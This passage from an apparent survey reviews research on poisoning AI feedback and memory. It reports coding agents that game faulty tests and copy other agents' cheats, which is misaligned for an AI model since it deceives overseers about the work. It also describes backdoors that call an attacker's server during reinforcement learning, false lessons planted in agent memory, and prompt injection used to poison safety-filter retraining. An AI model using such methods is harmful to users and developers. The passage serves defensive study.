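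In the main experiment with Qwen3 8B, the model never contacted the server during the first 144 training steps, but by step 300 it did so for nearly every question. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a contact rate of about 98%. Across the experiments, the rate rose to 40–98% on inputs like those used in training, and to 13–30% on held-out questions from other datasets.

The poisoned examples have to make the first few calls likely enough to occur during training. A model with fewer poisoned examples did not develop the habit in the same 600 training steps.

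Lai and colleagues also made a version that depends on a cue in the question. On held-out questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 consulted the server about 73% of the time when the cue was present and 7% when it was absent. For Qwen3 8B, the figures were about 30% and zero. This version needed fewer poisoned examples.

The attacker can read every question the model forwards, including private ones from users after release, and can add material to the correct answers. In one experiment, the server sent the model a request to copy a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer. Qwen3 8B copied it, received the reward for the correct answer and gradually learned the recommendation too. On 103 new questions about 3D printers, the share of its answers that mentioned the brand rose from 7% to 68%, even though the model no longer needed to contact the server. When the researchers replaced the recommendation with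 insecure code, the rate of insecure code in new programs rose from 6% to 72%.

Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the advertisement because it recognised an attempt to make it promote a product. It still sent questions to the server, because nothing about doing so was obviously suspicious. Its safety training therefore protected it against only one of the two uses of the server, and it might have copied a less conspicuous message.

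Two automatic checks of the training transcripts also failed. Llama Guard 3, which detects harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 transcripts, none of which contained a call to the server. A language model with general auditing instructions flagged 22 transcripts, only one of them correctly. Neither check targeted unusual tool use, and the researchers expect that a reviewer who looked specifically for it would find the calls.

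The attack is also demanding. The attacker must poison an earlier stage of training and keep a server available throughout reinforcement learning, and the developers must give the model internet access during training. Blocking unknown addresses would stop the attack. The server in these experiments could look up the answer to every training and test question, which is the best case for an attacker.

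The problem extends beyond this one server. Training can strengthen any planted habit that improves the reward. It tends to suppress habits that lower the reward and doesn't systematically strengthen those that don't affect it. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that passes its tests before reinforcement learning will still be safe afterwards.

### Choosing the questions on a leaderboard

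On public leaderboards, visitors enter a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site usually turns these votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry formula. In *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues point out that a model's supporters can raise its rank by choosing questions that suit it and then voting honestly. They call this strategic prompting.

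Suppose a model wins 40% of its comparisons in English and 80% in Hungarian. After 1,000 English votes, it has won 400. If its supporters then add 250 votes on Hungarian questions, it will have won 600 of 1,250 comparisons, or 48%. The supporters don't need to know which answer came from their model.

The researchers simulated this with about 100,000 public votes on 55 models from LMArena, a popular leaderboard. For each model, they found the language in which it ranked highest and added as many as 10,000 copies of existing votes in that language. Models rose by up to 15 places. Reka Core, for example, went from 33rd to 18th after they added votes on questions in Hungarian. As few as 500 added votes changed some ranks.

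A sudden increase in Hungarian questions would be easy to notice, but the questions don't have to be divided by language. When the researchers grouped them by features such as creativity or the need for mathematics, models still rose by up to 14 places.

Someone who can submit models to the leaderboard can also choose the competitors. They can lower the scores of a favoured model's rivals by adding copies of a model that usually beats those rivals but loses to the favoured one. Together with strategic prompting, this raised one model by 45 places.

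For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues did not try to manipulate live rankings. Their simulation may overstate what new votes would achieve, because some languages had as few as 20 votes, so a model's apparent strength in one of them could partly be luck. The number of votes needed also grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard, and LMArena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes.

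They suggest grouping similar questions and giving each group equal weight, so that extra questions in one group can't dominate the result. This limits strategic prompting but makes each vote in a small group count for more. Dishonest voters might then concentrate on rare languages, much as an attacker who poisons training data does best on subjects with few honest labels. Whoever defines the groups also influences what the ranking measures.

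The effect can spread beyond the leaderboard. If developers reuse the collected questions to test later models, those tests will favour models with the same strengths.

### When raters' standards rise by themselves

Harsher ratings often have an innocent explanation, though a developer who sees them might suspect manipulation. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena. It included only comparisons between fixed versions of models, so model updates could not explain a change in the votes. Voters could choose a winner, declare a tie or say that both answers were bad.

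For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Meanwhile, the models on the site improved so much that an average one from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against an average one from May 2023. Across all votes, voters rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%).

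Harder questions don't seem to explain the trend, which was still 1.6 points a month after the researchers controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the questions. A change in who voted isn't enough to explain it either. People whose votes spanned at least a month became harsher by 1.9 points a month, and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote.

Better models may have raised people's expectations. The data can't confirm this, because model quality rose almost steadily over time, and other influences may have done the same. It's also unclear from the votes whether people demanded more or noticed more flaws. The study identifies voters by network address, which may not always correspond to one person.

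Comparisons between answers were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.9 points a month. Drifting standards therefore probably affect labels such as "unsafe" or a thumbs-down more than they affect a choice between two answers. At 1.7 points a month, the drift adds up to about five points in three months, as much as the smallest increase in safety flags from feedback gerrymandering. The two figures measure different things, but a change of that size between two rounds of feedback is not good evidence of an attack.

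Fixed reference models can help separate the two explanations. For each of 18 frequently judged models, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include that model. Subtracting this shared drift reduced the average trend from 1.4 points a month to 0.2. A change that remains after such a correction and affects only one model or subject deserves investigation.

The correction has limits as a security measure. If an attacker made ratings of everything harsher at once, the developer would subtract that shared change along with the natural drift. Developers may also want to keep some of the drift, because people's needs can change. The data end in August 2024, so they don't show whether standards have kept rising at the same rate.

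### What an audit of labels can detect

An auditor can expose careless raters and some dishonest ones by having raters judge the same items twice, but none of the steering methods described here requires a rater to lie. Counting how much each person contributed would not reveal a gerrymandered assignment either.

Asking different people is more informative. If the auditor picks new judges at random for the same responses and they give far fewer "unsafe" verdicts, the original panels were unrepresentative. With three judges per response, the panels could have been unrepresentative by chance. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend that audits record the rule for assigning people, the information available to the organiser, and how much each person took part.

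To expose alignment tampering, an auditor has to change the answers rather than the judges, because new judges would also prefer the better answers, as the 20 human raters did. Hahm and colleagues tested pairs of similar answers in which only one mentioned AI, and their reward model scored that one higher in 76.9% of cases. This test works only for a bias that the auditor already suspects. It would also miss the bias when an outside reward model scores the answers, since those models passed the same test and still amplified the bias.

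An auditor can't tell from rechecking correct answers that they came from an attacker's server, so the auditor needs a log of the model's tool use during and after training. On a leaderboard, the auditor can look for evidence in the mix of questions and competitors by comparing it with earlier months or with a sample of ordinary use.

Even complete records may not show why someone made a choice. An organiser might send health questions to nurses because they know the subject, but nurses might also be stricter about health advice. The records would look the same if the organiser only wanted more "unsafe" verdicts. Assigning some questions by a neutral rule limits the organiser's influence whatever the motive, so the developer doesn't have to prove intent before acting.

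## False lessons in an agent's reflections and memory

An agent with a memory can change its own behaviour as soon as it finishes a task, whereas preference labels affect a model only when its developers train on them. A false lesson in the agent's memory can later cause errors in tasks unrelated to the person who prompted the lesson.

### From one episode to a standing rule

The memory cycle begins when the agent records an episode, including the task, its actions and the result. A filter removes episodes that aren't worth keeping, and the agent summarises the rest into rules or reusable procedures. When a similar task comes up, a search retrieves a rule or procedure and adds it to the text the agent works from, and the agent may follow it.

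Each step can go wrong without an attacker. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that learned only from failed attempts and never saw how a task was scored. When the researchers checked the resulting memory updates by hand, they found that the agents had blamed the wrong cause in 25% to 53% of them, depending on the agent and the tasks. In 20% to 35%, the agents left out a lesson's conditions or stated it with too much certainty when they wrote it down. For example, one agent turned "go back before a new search" into "always go back from a results page".

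A sound lesson can do harm when an agent retrieves it for the wrong task. *STRATA* (2026) describes an agent that, on a simulated science task, retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal and followed it exactly. The agent scored −100 on a type of task that an agent without memory could solve.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *OEP*, express the risk from a false rule as a product:

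P(failure) ≈ P(stored) × P(retrieved) × P(followed) × P(wrong for the task).

An attacker needs all four probabilities to be high, while a defender can reduce the damage by lowering any one of them.

Wang and colleagues argue that a false rule is more likely to go undetected if the agent wrote it. Filters often examine text as it arrives from users or documents, but the agent writes the rule after those checks. The rule also reads like a conclusion from experience, and the agent's summary may leave out where the rule came from and when it applies.

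The researchers assumed this extra trust in their theory but did not measure it directly. Their closest test compared agents that summarised cases into rules with agents that only saw the cases. The attack succeeded on 59% of mathematics questions with summarising and 47% without it. The difference could come from greater trust in the rule or from its wider scope.

### True cases that teach a false rule

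In these experiments, an ordinary user gave the agent ten cases through normal conversation, without access to its memory or standing instructions. According to the study, each case has a solution that is right for its unusual circumstances but unreliable for ordinary tasks. In one example, severe weather ruined trips an agent had booked without checking the forecast. The agent concluded that it must check the weather before every travel booking, and later did so for a user flying to an indoor business meeting.

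In a medical example, the agent learned to prefer whichever diagnosis could have the most severe consequences. It then chose dengue fever for a patient whose joint pain pointed to chikungunya, which is less often fatal.

The table compares agents that learned from ordinary experience with agents that learned from the attacker's cases. The two agents used different software as well as different models.

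| Measure | GPT-4o agent, ordinary experience | GPT-4o agent, attacked | GPT-5.4 agent, ordinary experience | GPT-5.4 agent, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, school mathematics | 91% | 40% | 99% | 29% |
| Accuracy, medical exam questions | 87% | 43% | 93% | 69% |
| Accuracy, tool use | 98% | 87% | 100% | 96% |
| Average steps per tool task | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

Without memory, the two agents scored 83% and 96% in mathematics, much higher than with the false rules. Accuracy in tool use fell less because these rules mainly added unnecessary steps, which took extra time and money but often didn't change the result.

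Checking whether each stored case is true does not show whether the cases are representative. Suppose a shortcut works on all ten stored problems but on only 5% of ordinary ones. A checker that looks for false statements will correctly approve all ten. Because nothing in the ten cases shows how unusual they are, an agent that sees only them will conclude that the shortcut always works. Testing the shortcut on ordinary problems would expose the mistake.

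Wang and colleagues tried an AI auditor that looked for harmful, false or illogical content. It lowered the attack's success rate in mathematics from 59% to 40%. The same auditor cut the success rates of four other attacks, which plant openly bad instructions or records, to 15% or less.

The successful attack combined unrepresentative cases with warnings of severe consequences if the agent ignored the lesson. Without these warnings, the attack succeeded on only 15% of the mathematics questions. It was also weak when most of the material the agent reflected on consisted of ordinary cases. The printed medical cases don't quite fit the description of correct solutions, because each gives an answer and then calls it a fatal error. The study shows that plausible material can produce a harmful rule, but a record containing only true cases was much less effective.

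The researchers suggest that more capable models may be more vulnerable because they are better at inferring and following rules. In mathematics, the attack succeeded 31% of the time against GPT-4o mini and 59% against GPT-4o. The medical results show the opposite pattern, since the GPT-5.4 agent lost 24 percentage points and the less capable GPT-4o agent lost 44.

### Openly bad records and the harm they do

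Other attacks put bad advice into memory directly, disguised as a record of past success. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) did this through a document that a data-analysis agent read while working. Ten of the 110 records in the resulting memory store recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation. Over 12 ordinary requests, these records accounted for 23 of the agent's 48 retrievals (47.9%).

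The bad records made up only 9% of the store, but they resembled common requests. The agent also combined two searches, one for similar words and one for similar meaning, so a record had to rank highly in only one of them. These figures measure how often the agent saw bad advice, not how often it followed the advice or what harm resulted.

Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Success to Attack Severity*, measured the harm. They define an agent's loss as the share of a task's requirements that it fails to meet, and the severity of an attack as

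severity = average loss with altered memory − average loss with clean memory.

A measure that counts any failure as a success for the attacker gives the same rating to an attack that makes an agent miss one of three requirements and an attack that makes it miss all three. Severity, the share of requirements missed, is 0.33 for the first attack and 1 for the second. In the researchers' example, a customer-service note requires a supervisor's approval for refunds above $500. A false note that an account already has this approval could affect many later decisions.

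Choosing among the same possible memory changes by success rate raised the success rate by 17.8 percentage points over random choice, but raised the added loss by only 0.013. Choosing by severity raised the added loss by 0.100. A developer who fixes the attacks with the highest success rates first may therefore leave more harmful ones in place. In the same study, MemoryGraft's severity against GPT-4o was 0.278 on one set of tasks and 0.092 on another, with a margin of error that included zero for the second.

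### Finding the entry responsible

*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find bad memories after an agent has done something harmful. The auditor repeats the failed task several times, each time without one of the memories the agent had used. If the harm disappears, the missing memory was probably responsible. The auditor also looks for memories that contradict similar ones, combines the scores from both checks, and removes the most suspicious memories.

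With GPT-4o, this defense cut an attack's success rate from 70% to zero on question answering and from 83% to zero on a shopping task. Removing the same number of memories at random did not help. In question answering, the success rate was 32% when memories were removed using replay alone and 46% using contradictions alone. Reaching zero also depended on how the two scores were weighted. With a somewhat higher or lower weight for replay, about 30% of the attacks still worked.

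The method became much less effective when about a quarter of the memory was bad. In question answering, it stopped every attack when 20% of the entries were bad, but 60% of attacks succeeded when 25% were bad. If several entries support the same harmful action, removing one doesn't prevent the action because the others still lead to it. The bad entries are also consistent with one another, so fewer look out of place.

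Reading the logs can't always replace these replays. Zou and colleagues prove that if two different false memories would leave identical logs, an auditor can't tell from the logs which one caused the harm. When they removed the altered fact, the severity fell by 0.34, compared with 0.02 when they removed an irrelevant one. Such tests can begin only after someone has noticed a failure, so an agent that checks the weather too often might never be tested.

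### When polite thanks count as success

False lessons can also reach a model's weights through daily training. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) followed a small shopping model that handled 30 simulated requests a day. Each night, training adjusted a small set of added weights using the attempts a judge had accepted. The judge was a separate model that read the user's reaction but could not see whether the purchase was right. A false positive was a failed attempt that the judge accepted as a lesson.

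When the model learned from attempts selected by their true outcome, its test score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100. Two of five runs reached 55 and 57 when the judge instead selected attempts by reading realistic user reactions. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. That night, each of these three had learned from one to three attempts in which the shopper thanked the model for trying and left without buying anything.

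These runs became locked in because the model's failures changed the mix of attempts that the judge saw. In this shop, the model mainly had to learn to complete a purchase, but after the false lessons it hardly ever bought anything.

As an example with invented rates, suppose the judge accepts 60% of successes and 5% of failures. A model that succeeds on 20 of 30 requests a day then produces an average of 12 true lessons and 0.5 false ones. If it drops to one success a day, it produces 0.6 true lessons and 1.45 false ones, so most of the lessons are false even though the judge's acceptance rates have not changed.

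Training also repeated the most recent examples every night, and old examples dropped out only when new ones arrived. When there were few new lessons, the model kept training on the bad ones. In the three collapsed runs, 96% to 100% of lessons came from failed attempts.

The first night was especially risky because a run had at most six lessons, so one mistake could make up most of the training. Across three versions of the judge, seven of 20 runs learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those seven ended with scores between 0 and 3.

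Kongsilp then built a stricter judge that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. On recorded reactions, it misread 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, down from 15.8%. The test was not independent, because the judge's instructions included an example very close to the earlier failure. Four of five new runs scored 53 to 60 after two weeks, while the fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up.

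By day 60, the scores of the four surviving runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, although few of their lessons were false. The stricter judge accepted only about two lessons a day, but the experiment does not show whether having so few lessons caused the decline. Letting the model judge its own attempts worked no better. In a year-long test where it also received the user's comments, its average score peaked at 52 and ended at 5.

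Reading users' reactions more accurately cannot reveal what the users don't know. In a customer-service test, customers could not see whether the agent had completed their request. They sincerely thanked it after many failures, and 80% of the conversations that the judge accepted were unsuccessful.

Nobody attacked these models, but a user could deliberately thank an assistant for its failures. The attack would probably be easiest on a personal device, where one user supplies all the feedback. The models had only 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights and the users were simulated, so the speed of collapse may not apply to larger systems.

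### How a record of cheating spreads it

When agents share a record of their work, one agent can take another's error as a lesson. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and registered the design and predictions of each in advance. The agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong result, so correct code failed it. They were instructed not to write code around the tests and to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

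Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, each agent could read its teammates' earlier code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

This difference might exist partly because some problems are easier to cheat on. Vaid therefore also planted records and varied one detail at a time. Adding a single accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1.

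An accepted cheat suggests to other agents that cheating is allowed and shows them how to do it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But the method also matters. An anonymous piece of cheating code raised the number of lone agents that cheated from 4 to 12 out of 60, and most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected.

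In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. The next agent could still see how to cheat from the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat there (34%) cheated.

The 34% is hard to interpret because this experiment had no comparison group with an empty record. In other experiments, agents with an empty record cheated from 0% to 44% of the time, and much more often if their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

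Networks of 256 agents without any acceptance labels provide better evidence that the code itself spreads cheating. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Agents can therefore learn an error from a record of it, even if the system never approves the error. An attacker may only need to get a bad submission into a shared record.

The habit of cheating spread less through written notes than it persisted within the same agent. Among agents that moved on to a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent received only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Agents also copied a cheat more often when the record attributed it to a teammate (84 of 84) than to their own earlier attempt (72 of 84), which suggests that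 they do not always trust their own past work more than someone else's.

Models differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But a model that resists one kind of cheat may still copy another. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found a different ranking with other models and another kind of cheat. After seeing ten submissions from an agent that had learned to cheat in training, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the cheat in 85% of its own submissions, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 0.4%.

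### Deciding which lessons to keep

Before storing a rule, a system can test it on ordinary tasks. The test should check more than whether the rule is true, because a true rule may not help on new tasks. When Zhao and colleagues kept only lessons that people had verified, agents recovered more often on the tasks those lessons came from. On new tasks, however, these agents did no better than agents without memory in four of five comparisons.

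Selecting lessons by their effect works better. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), an agent learned from failures on 16 tasks, and a filter tested the lessons on 12 others. On a further 86 tasks, the accepted lessons raised the success rate by 9 to 17 percentage points. The lessons helped only on tasks that involved the kind of failure they addressed.

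Searching for a wider range of cases before storing a rule cut the success rate of Wang and colleagues' attack in mathematics from 59% to 37%. A debate between several agents cut it to 29%. Testing should work best if the attacker cannot choose the test cases.

Srivastava and He propose that an agent sign the records of its own successful work and ignore unsigned ones, though they did not test this. Signatures could keep out records planted from outside, but an agent would also sign a false rule it had written itself. The record therefore also needs to name the users and documents the rule came from.

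This would also make it possible to require independent support. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) describes a memory that activates a rule only after two episodes support it, but one attacker with ten cases could meet that requirement. Two episodes from unrelated sources would be better evidence. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a filter that keeps a lesson only if an observed result links the agent's choice to progress or to avoiding an error. The filter could exclude warnings about imagined disasters, as long as the system doesn't treat a user's story as an observed result.

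A lesson should also state when it applies. *CAVE-Mem* (2026) attaches explicit conditions of use to each lesson and can withhold the lesson when those conditions aren't met. *STRATA* links procedures to contrasting cases, so a search also brings up a warning about the opposite goal. This raised the average score on the science tasks from 78.7 to as high as 96.7.

Expiry limits the damage from false lessons that pass these checks. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, bad outcomes reduce a rule's confidence score, which makes the agent less likely to retrieve it and more likely to delete it when memory is full. Waiting for new entries to push out old ones is less reliable. The shopping model's bad lessons stayed because few new ones arrived, and in the tool-use tests by Wang and colleagues, the attack still succeeded 72% of the time after 50 ordinary requests. Expiry also deletes true lessons,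 and an attacker could speed up the removal of a good rule by making it appear to fail.

A harmful instruction is hard to remove from memory when it shares an entry with a useful fact. *memorywire* (2026) tested recovery from 30 planted entries and found that automatic methods failed in every such case, because deleting the instruction would also delete the fact. Its solution is to set these entries aside for a person to review. Storing each claim separately, with its own source, would probably make such entries less common.

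Hiding rejected work from other agents is the most direct way to address the spread of cheating, but Vaid did not test it. It would probably also prevent those agents from learning from failed attempts. A system could keep the rejected code in a log for auditors and send the team only a warning about the faulty test. In Vaid's experiments, a warning in the team chat reduced cheating from 54 to 18 of 84 agents when the cheat had no label. When the cheat was already marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning, so the warning has to reach the team before the system accepts the work.

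## Safety filters that learn from the attacks they see

A safety filter is a classifier that reads incoming emails, web requests or chatbot requests and blocks those that look like attacks. An agent that reads a record of cheating may copy it, but a filter needs bad examples to learn what to block. Attackers change their methods once a filter blocks them, so developers keep retraining it on the attacks that got through. As a result, attackers write part of the filter's training data. A false positive here is a harmless email or request that the filter flags as an attack.

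### Early attacks on spam filters and network monitors

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter that an organisation might retrain every week on its incoming mail. They assumed that an attacker could write emails but not choose their labels. Every attack email entered the training data correctly labelled as spam.

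SpamBayes gives each word a score based on how often it appears in spam and in good mail:

score = share of spam with the word / (share of spam with the word + share of good mail with the word).

Suppose a word appears in 10 of 5,000 spam emails and 50 of 5,000 good ones. Its score is 0.2% / (0.2% + 1.0%) = 0.17, so the filter treats it as a sign of good mail. An attacker then sends 101 spam emails that each contain a whole dictionary. The word now appears in 111 of 5,101 spam emails, its score rises to 0.69, and the filter treats it as a sign of spam. The score of a word found in half of all emails would hardly change, so the attack works mainly through less common words. Poisoned preference labels are likewise most effective on subjects with few honest labels.

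In the experiments, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of good mail when 1% of its training messages were attack emails containing 90,000 common words. The attacker supplied a much larger share of the text than of the messages. At 2% of the messages, the attack emails contained more than six times as many words as all the others combined.

A narrower attack needs some knowledge of the victim. To keep a rival's bid from reaching a customer, a company can send the customer spam containing the names of the rival, its products and its staff. With 300 attack emails and a 5,000-message inbox, correctly guessing 30% of the words in the target email changed the filter's classification of it in 60% of cases.

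Nelson and colleagues tried a defence that trains a small filter with and without each new message and rejects the message if it harms the filter's performance too much. In a small test, the defence caught every dictionary email and rejected no ordinary spam. It could not detect the narrower attack, because the only email that attack would harm had not arrived yet.

They also describe an earlier attack on Autograph, a system that wrote blocking rules based on traffic from suspicious computers. The attacker first did something suspicious and then sent traffic that resembled legitimate use, so Autograph wrote rules that blocked legitimate users.

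Other security systems learn what is normal and flag whatever deviates from it. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies how attackers can manipulate the training data of such a network monitor to make it miss a later attack, and presents a defence for one type of monitor.

An attacker can gradually shift what a monitor treats as normal. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when a week's traffic exceeds the previous week's by more than 20%. Traffic is normally 100 units, and the attack needs 200, so jumping straight to 200 would set off the alarm. If the attacker instead increases traffic by 18% a week, it reaches 118, 139, 164 and 194 units without an alarm. In the fifth week the alarm level is about 233, so 200 units pass as normal.

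A monitor that averaged the past 50 weeks would be much harder to shift. One week at 118 units would raise its alarm level only from 120 to about 120.4. But it would keep raising false alarms long after a genuine increase in traffic, so such systems tend to favour recent data.

### How Rapid Response multiplies an example

Chatbot filters have to keep up with new jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety training. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to update a filter from only a few examples of a jailbreak. First, a review of the chatbot's past answers identifies a jailbreak that worked. A language model then writes variants that use the same technique to ask for other harmful things. Finally, the developers retrain the filter on these variants and on harmless requests.

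The researchers tested this on six kinds of jailbreak. After seeing one example of each, the best filter cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by 99.6% on average, and of altered versions by 93.6%. It refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

Without variants, 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when the model tried 1,000 times to generate variants for each kind of jailbreak. The researchers repeated the original example to make both training sets the same size, so the gain came from variety. It is unclear from a single jailbreak whether its subject, wording or technique is the warning sign. Variants that change the subject but keep the technique make this clearer.

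The same step gives a hostile example more influence. Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who knew the method might find ways to exploit it, and Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) did so in *Rapid Poison*. They note that Anthropic uses Rapid Response in its production safeguards, but they ran their experiments on their own copy of the process.

The training set had 6,000 items, half harmless requests and half jailbreak variants. For each of three kinds of jailbreak, a model turned 300 examples into 1,000 variants, an average of 3.33 per example. Eighteen hostile examples therefore supplied about 60 items, or 1% of the training set. This is an upper limit, because the attack on the variant-writing step sometimes failed.

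Each example has more influence on a filter when the developer has fewer of them. In the fastest version of Rapid Response, a single example is the source of all the variants of that kind of jailbreak. A developer who reacts as soon as a new jailbreak appears therefore gives the person who submitted it the most influence over the filter.

### Making harmless requests look dangerous

The attacker in *Rapid Poison* can submit jailbreaks but can't change any labels or harmless examples. Each submission is a working jailbreak that also contains a prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in material that a model is supposed to process only as data. The injection makes the variant-writing model produce harmless requests with a feature the attacker chooses, such as a legal subject. These requests enter the training set labeled as jailbreaks, so the filter learns to associate the feature with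 danger.

Checking whether each submission is a real jailbreak doesn't expose the attack. An AI checker classified 97% of the hostile examples as harmful, compared with 90% of ordinary jailbreaks.

The table shows how often the retrained filter, based on Meta's Llama Guard 4, flagged harmless questions on academic subjects after 1% poisoning. Without poisoning, it flagged almost none of them, whatever their format.

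| Target of the attack | Harmless requests flagged on the target | Harmless requests flagged elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 100% | 0% to 23% in other formats |
| Text in JSON, a data format | 100% | 0% to 8% in other formats |
| Questions on professional law | 98% | 8% to 28% on international law, 0% to 10% on unrelated subjects |
| Five subjects, attacked separately | 78% on average | 5% on average |
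| Requests that mention ChatGPT | 95% | Under 12% for those that mention Claude or Gemini |

The filter appears to have learned the multiple-choice format itself, because it also flagged every multiple-choice question in a different set of science questions. Results varied more when the attack targeted a subject, with the filter flagging 96% of questions for econometrics but only 47% for high-school biology. The attack on econometrics also affected related subjects such as machine learning.

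The damage is narrower when the poisoned requests closely resemble the safe ones. If they differ only in mentioning ChatGPT, the name is the only feature that separates "safe" from "unsafe", so the filter learns to react to it. With less similar requests, the filter also flagged 48% of harmless requests about Claude, compared with 19% in the matching test with similar ones.

A broader attack is possible but less efficient. Poisoning 5% of the training set made the filter flag 39% to 50% of ordinary requests in four collections, compared with about 1% to 3% without poisoning. In the same study, poisoning also made the filter miss some real attacks.

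Most of the effect depended on taking control of the variant-writing model. Without a prompt injection, attacks on the three chatbot names produced false alarm rates of only 6% to 9.5%. The experiments also assume that the developers select the attacker's submissions as examples, which may be hard to achieve at a service that receives thousands of reports.

### Why false alarms are a security failure

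A filter that blocks harmless requests denies service to the people who make them. An attacker can choose the victims, such as law students or the customers of a particular company, by choosing the feature that triggers the block. The filter still stops jailbreaks, so a test that measures only missed attacks will not reveal the problem.

Even a test for false alarms can miss a narrow attack if it measures only the average rate. If law questions make up 0.5% of a chatbot's traffic, blocking 98% of them raises the overall rate of blocked requests by about half a percentage point. The developers may not notice unless they test law questions separately or listen to complaints from the people who ask them.

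Broad false alarms are useful to an attacker because the operator notices them and may loosen the filter in response. Suppose a filter blocks every request with a danger score above 0.5, and poisoning raises the scores of many harmless requests to 0.8. The operator can restore service by raising the limit to 0.85, but real attacks with scores between 0.5 and 0.85 will then get through, even though the attacker never taught the filter that any attack is safe.

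Nelson and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they let SpamBayes adjust its own thresholds after the dictionary attack. The filter no longer labelled any good mail as spam, but it labelled almost all of the spam "unsure". Users who switched the filter off would see all the spam.

### A firewall that learns from live traffic

Poisoning can also break a filter without causing false alarms. *WAPP* (2026) studies a web firewall that learns what people normally type into each field of a website and blocks everything else. A false alarm here is a legitimate entry that the firewall blocks. The attacker tries to get malicious input into the training data as an example of normal use.

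The rule for a username field blocked all ten test attacks when its training data was clean. When 0.2% of the training requests were malicious, or roughly two alongside about 990 clean ones, it admitted 17% of the attacks on average. At 0.5%, or roughly five malicious requests, it admitted half, and at 1% it admitted all of them.

Throughout the test, the firewall blocked none of the 15 legitimate usernames. Poison of this kind only widens the range of input that the firewall accepts, so it gives legitimate users nothing to complain about. An operator who relied on complaints to detect problems would therefore miss the failure, and measuring only missed attacks would leave out the drawbacks of the repair.

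The most important part of that repair is a rule that accepts a special character, such as a comma, only if it appears in at least 90% of the observed entries, so a few malicious requests aren't enough to get a character accepted. With the full set of defences, the firewall admitted no test attacks even when 10% of the training requests were malicious. But it also blocked 12 of the 15 legitimate usernames and every legitimate entry in a free-text comment field. Only 47% of ordinary comments contained a comma, for example, so the firewall rejected any comment that had one.

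Lowering the requirement to 10% solved this problem for usernames in another test. The firewall then accepted all 43 legitimate usernames and still blocked 13 real attacks, though it let through two harmless probes designed to test its limits. However, the lower requirement is easier for an attacker to meet. In a separate experiment, a simulated attacker got a chosen character into as many as 50% of the observed entries, which would have been more than enough to meet the 10% requirement, though it was too few for the 90% one.

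### Retraining in production with human confirmation

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot filter that the Chinese security company Sangfor has been updating in production since April 2026. The company's security staff confirm each new threat and collect at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, check them and retrain the filter. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the earlier manual process. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without further human help.

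Two features of this process should make false alarms less likely. First, for every new threat, the models also write harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, such as role-play without a harmful aim or questions about avoiding gambling, so the filter can't succeed by blocking a whole style or subject. In the test, the filter wrongly blocked 67% of harmless role-play requests before the role-play update and 1.7% afterwards. Second, the process checks whether each example labelled harmful really is harmful, which might catch the mislabelled requests that *Rapid Poison* relies on.

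Ming and colleagues argue that human confirmation keeps the evidence clean and makes the process hard to poison, but they report no poisoning test. Staff who check only whether a jailbreak is real would approve most of the hostile examples in *Rapid Poison*, though they might notice the planted instructions if they read the whole text. They also approve examples before the models write training data from them, so they may never see that data.

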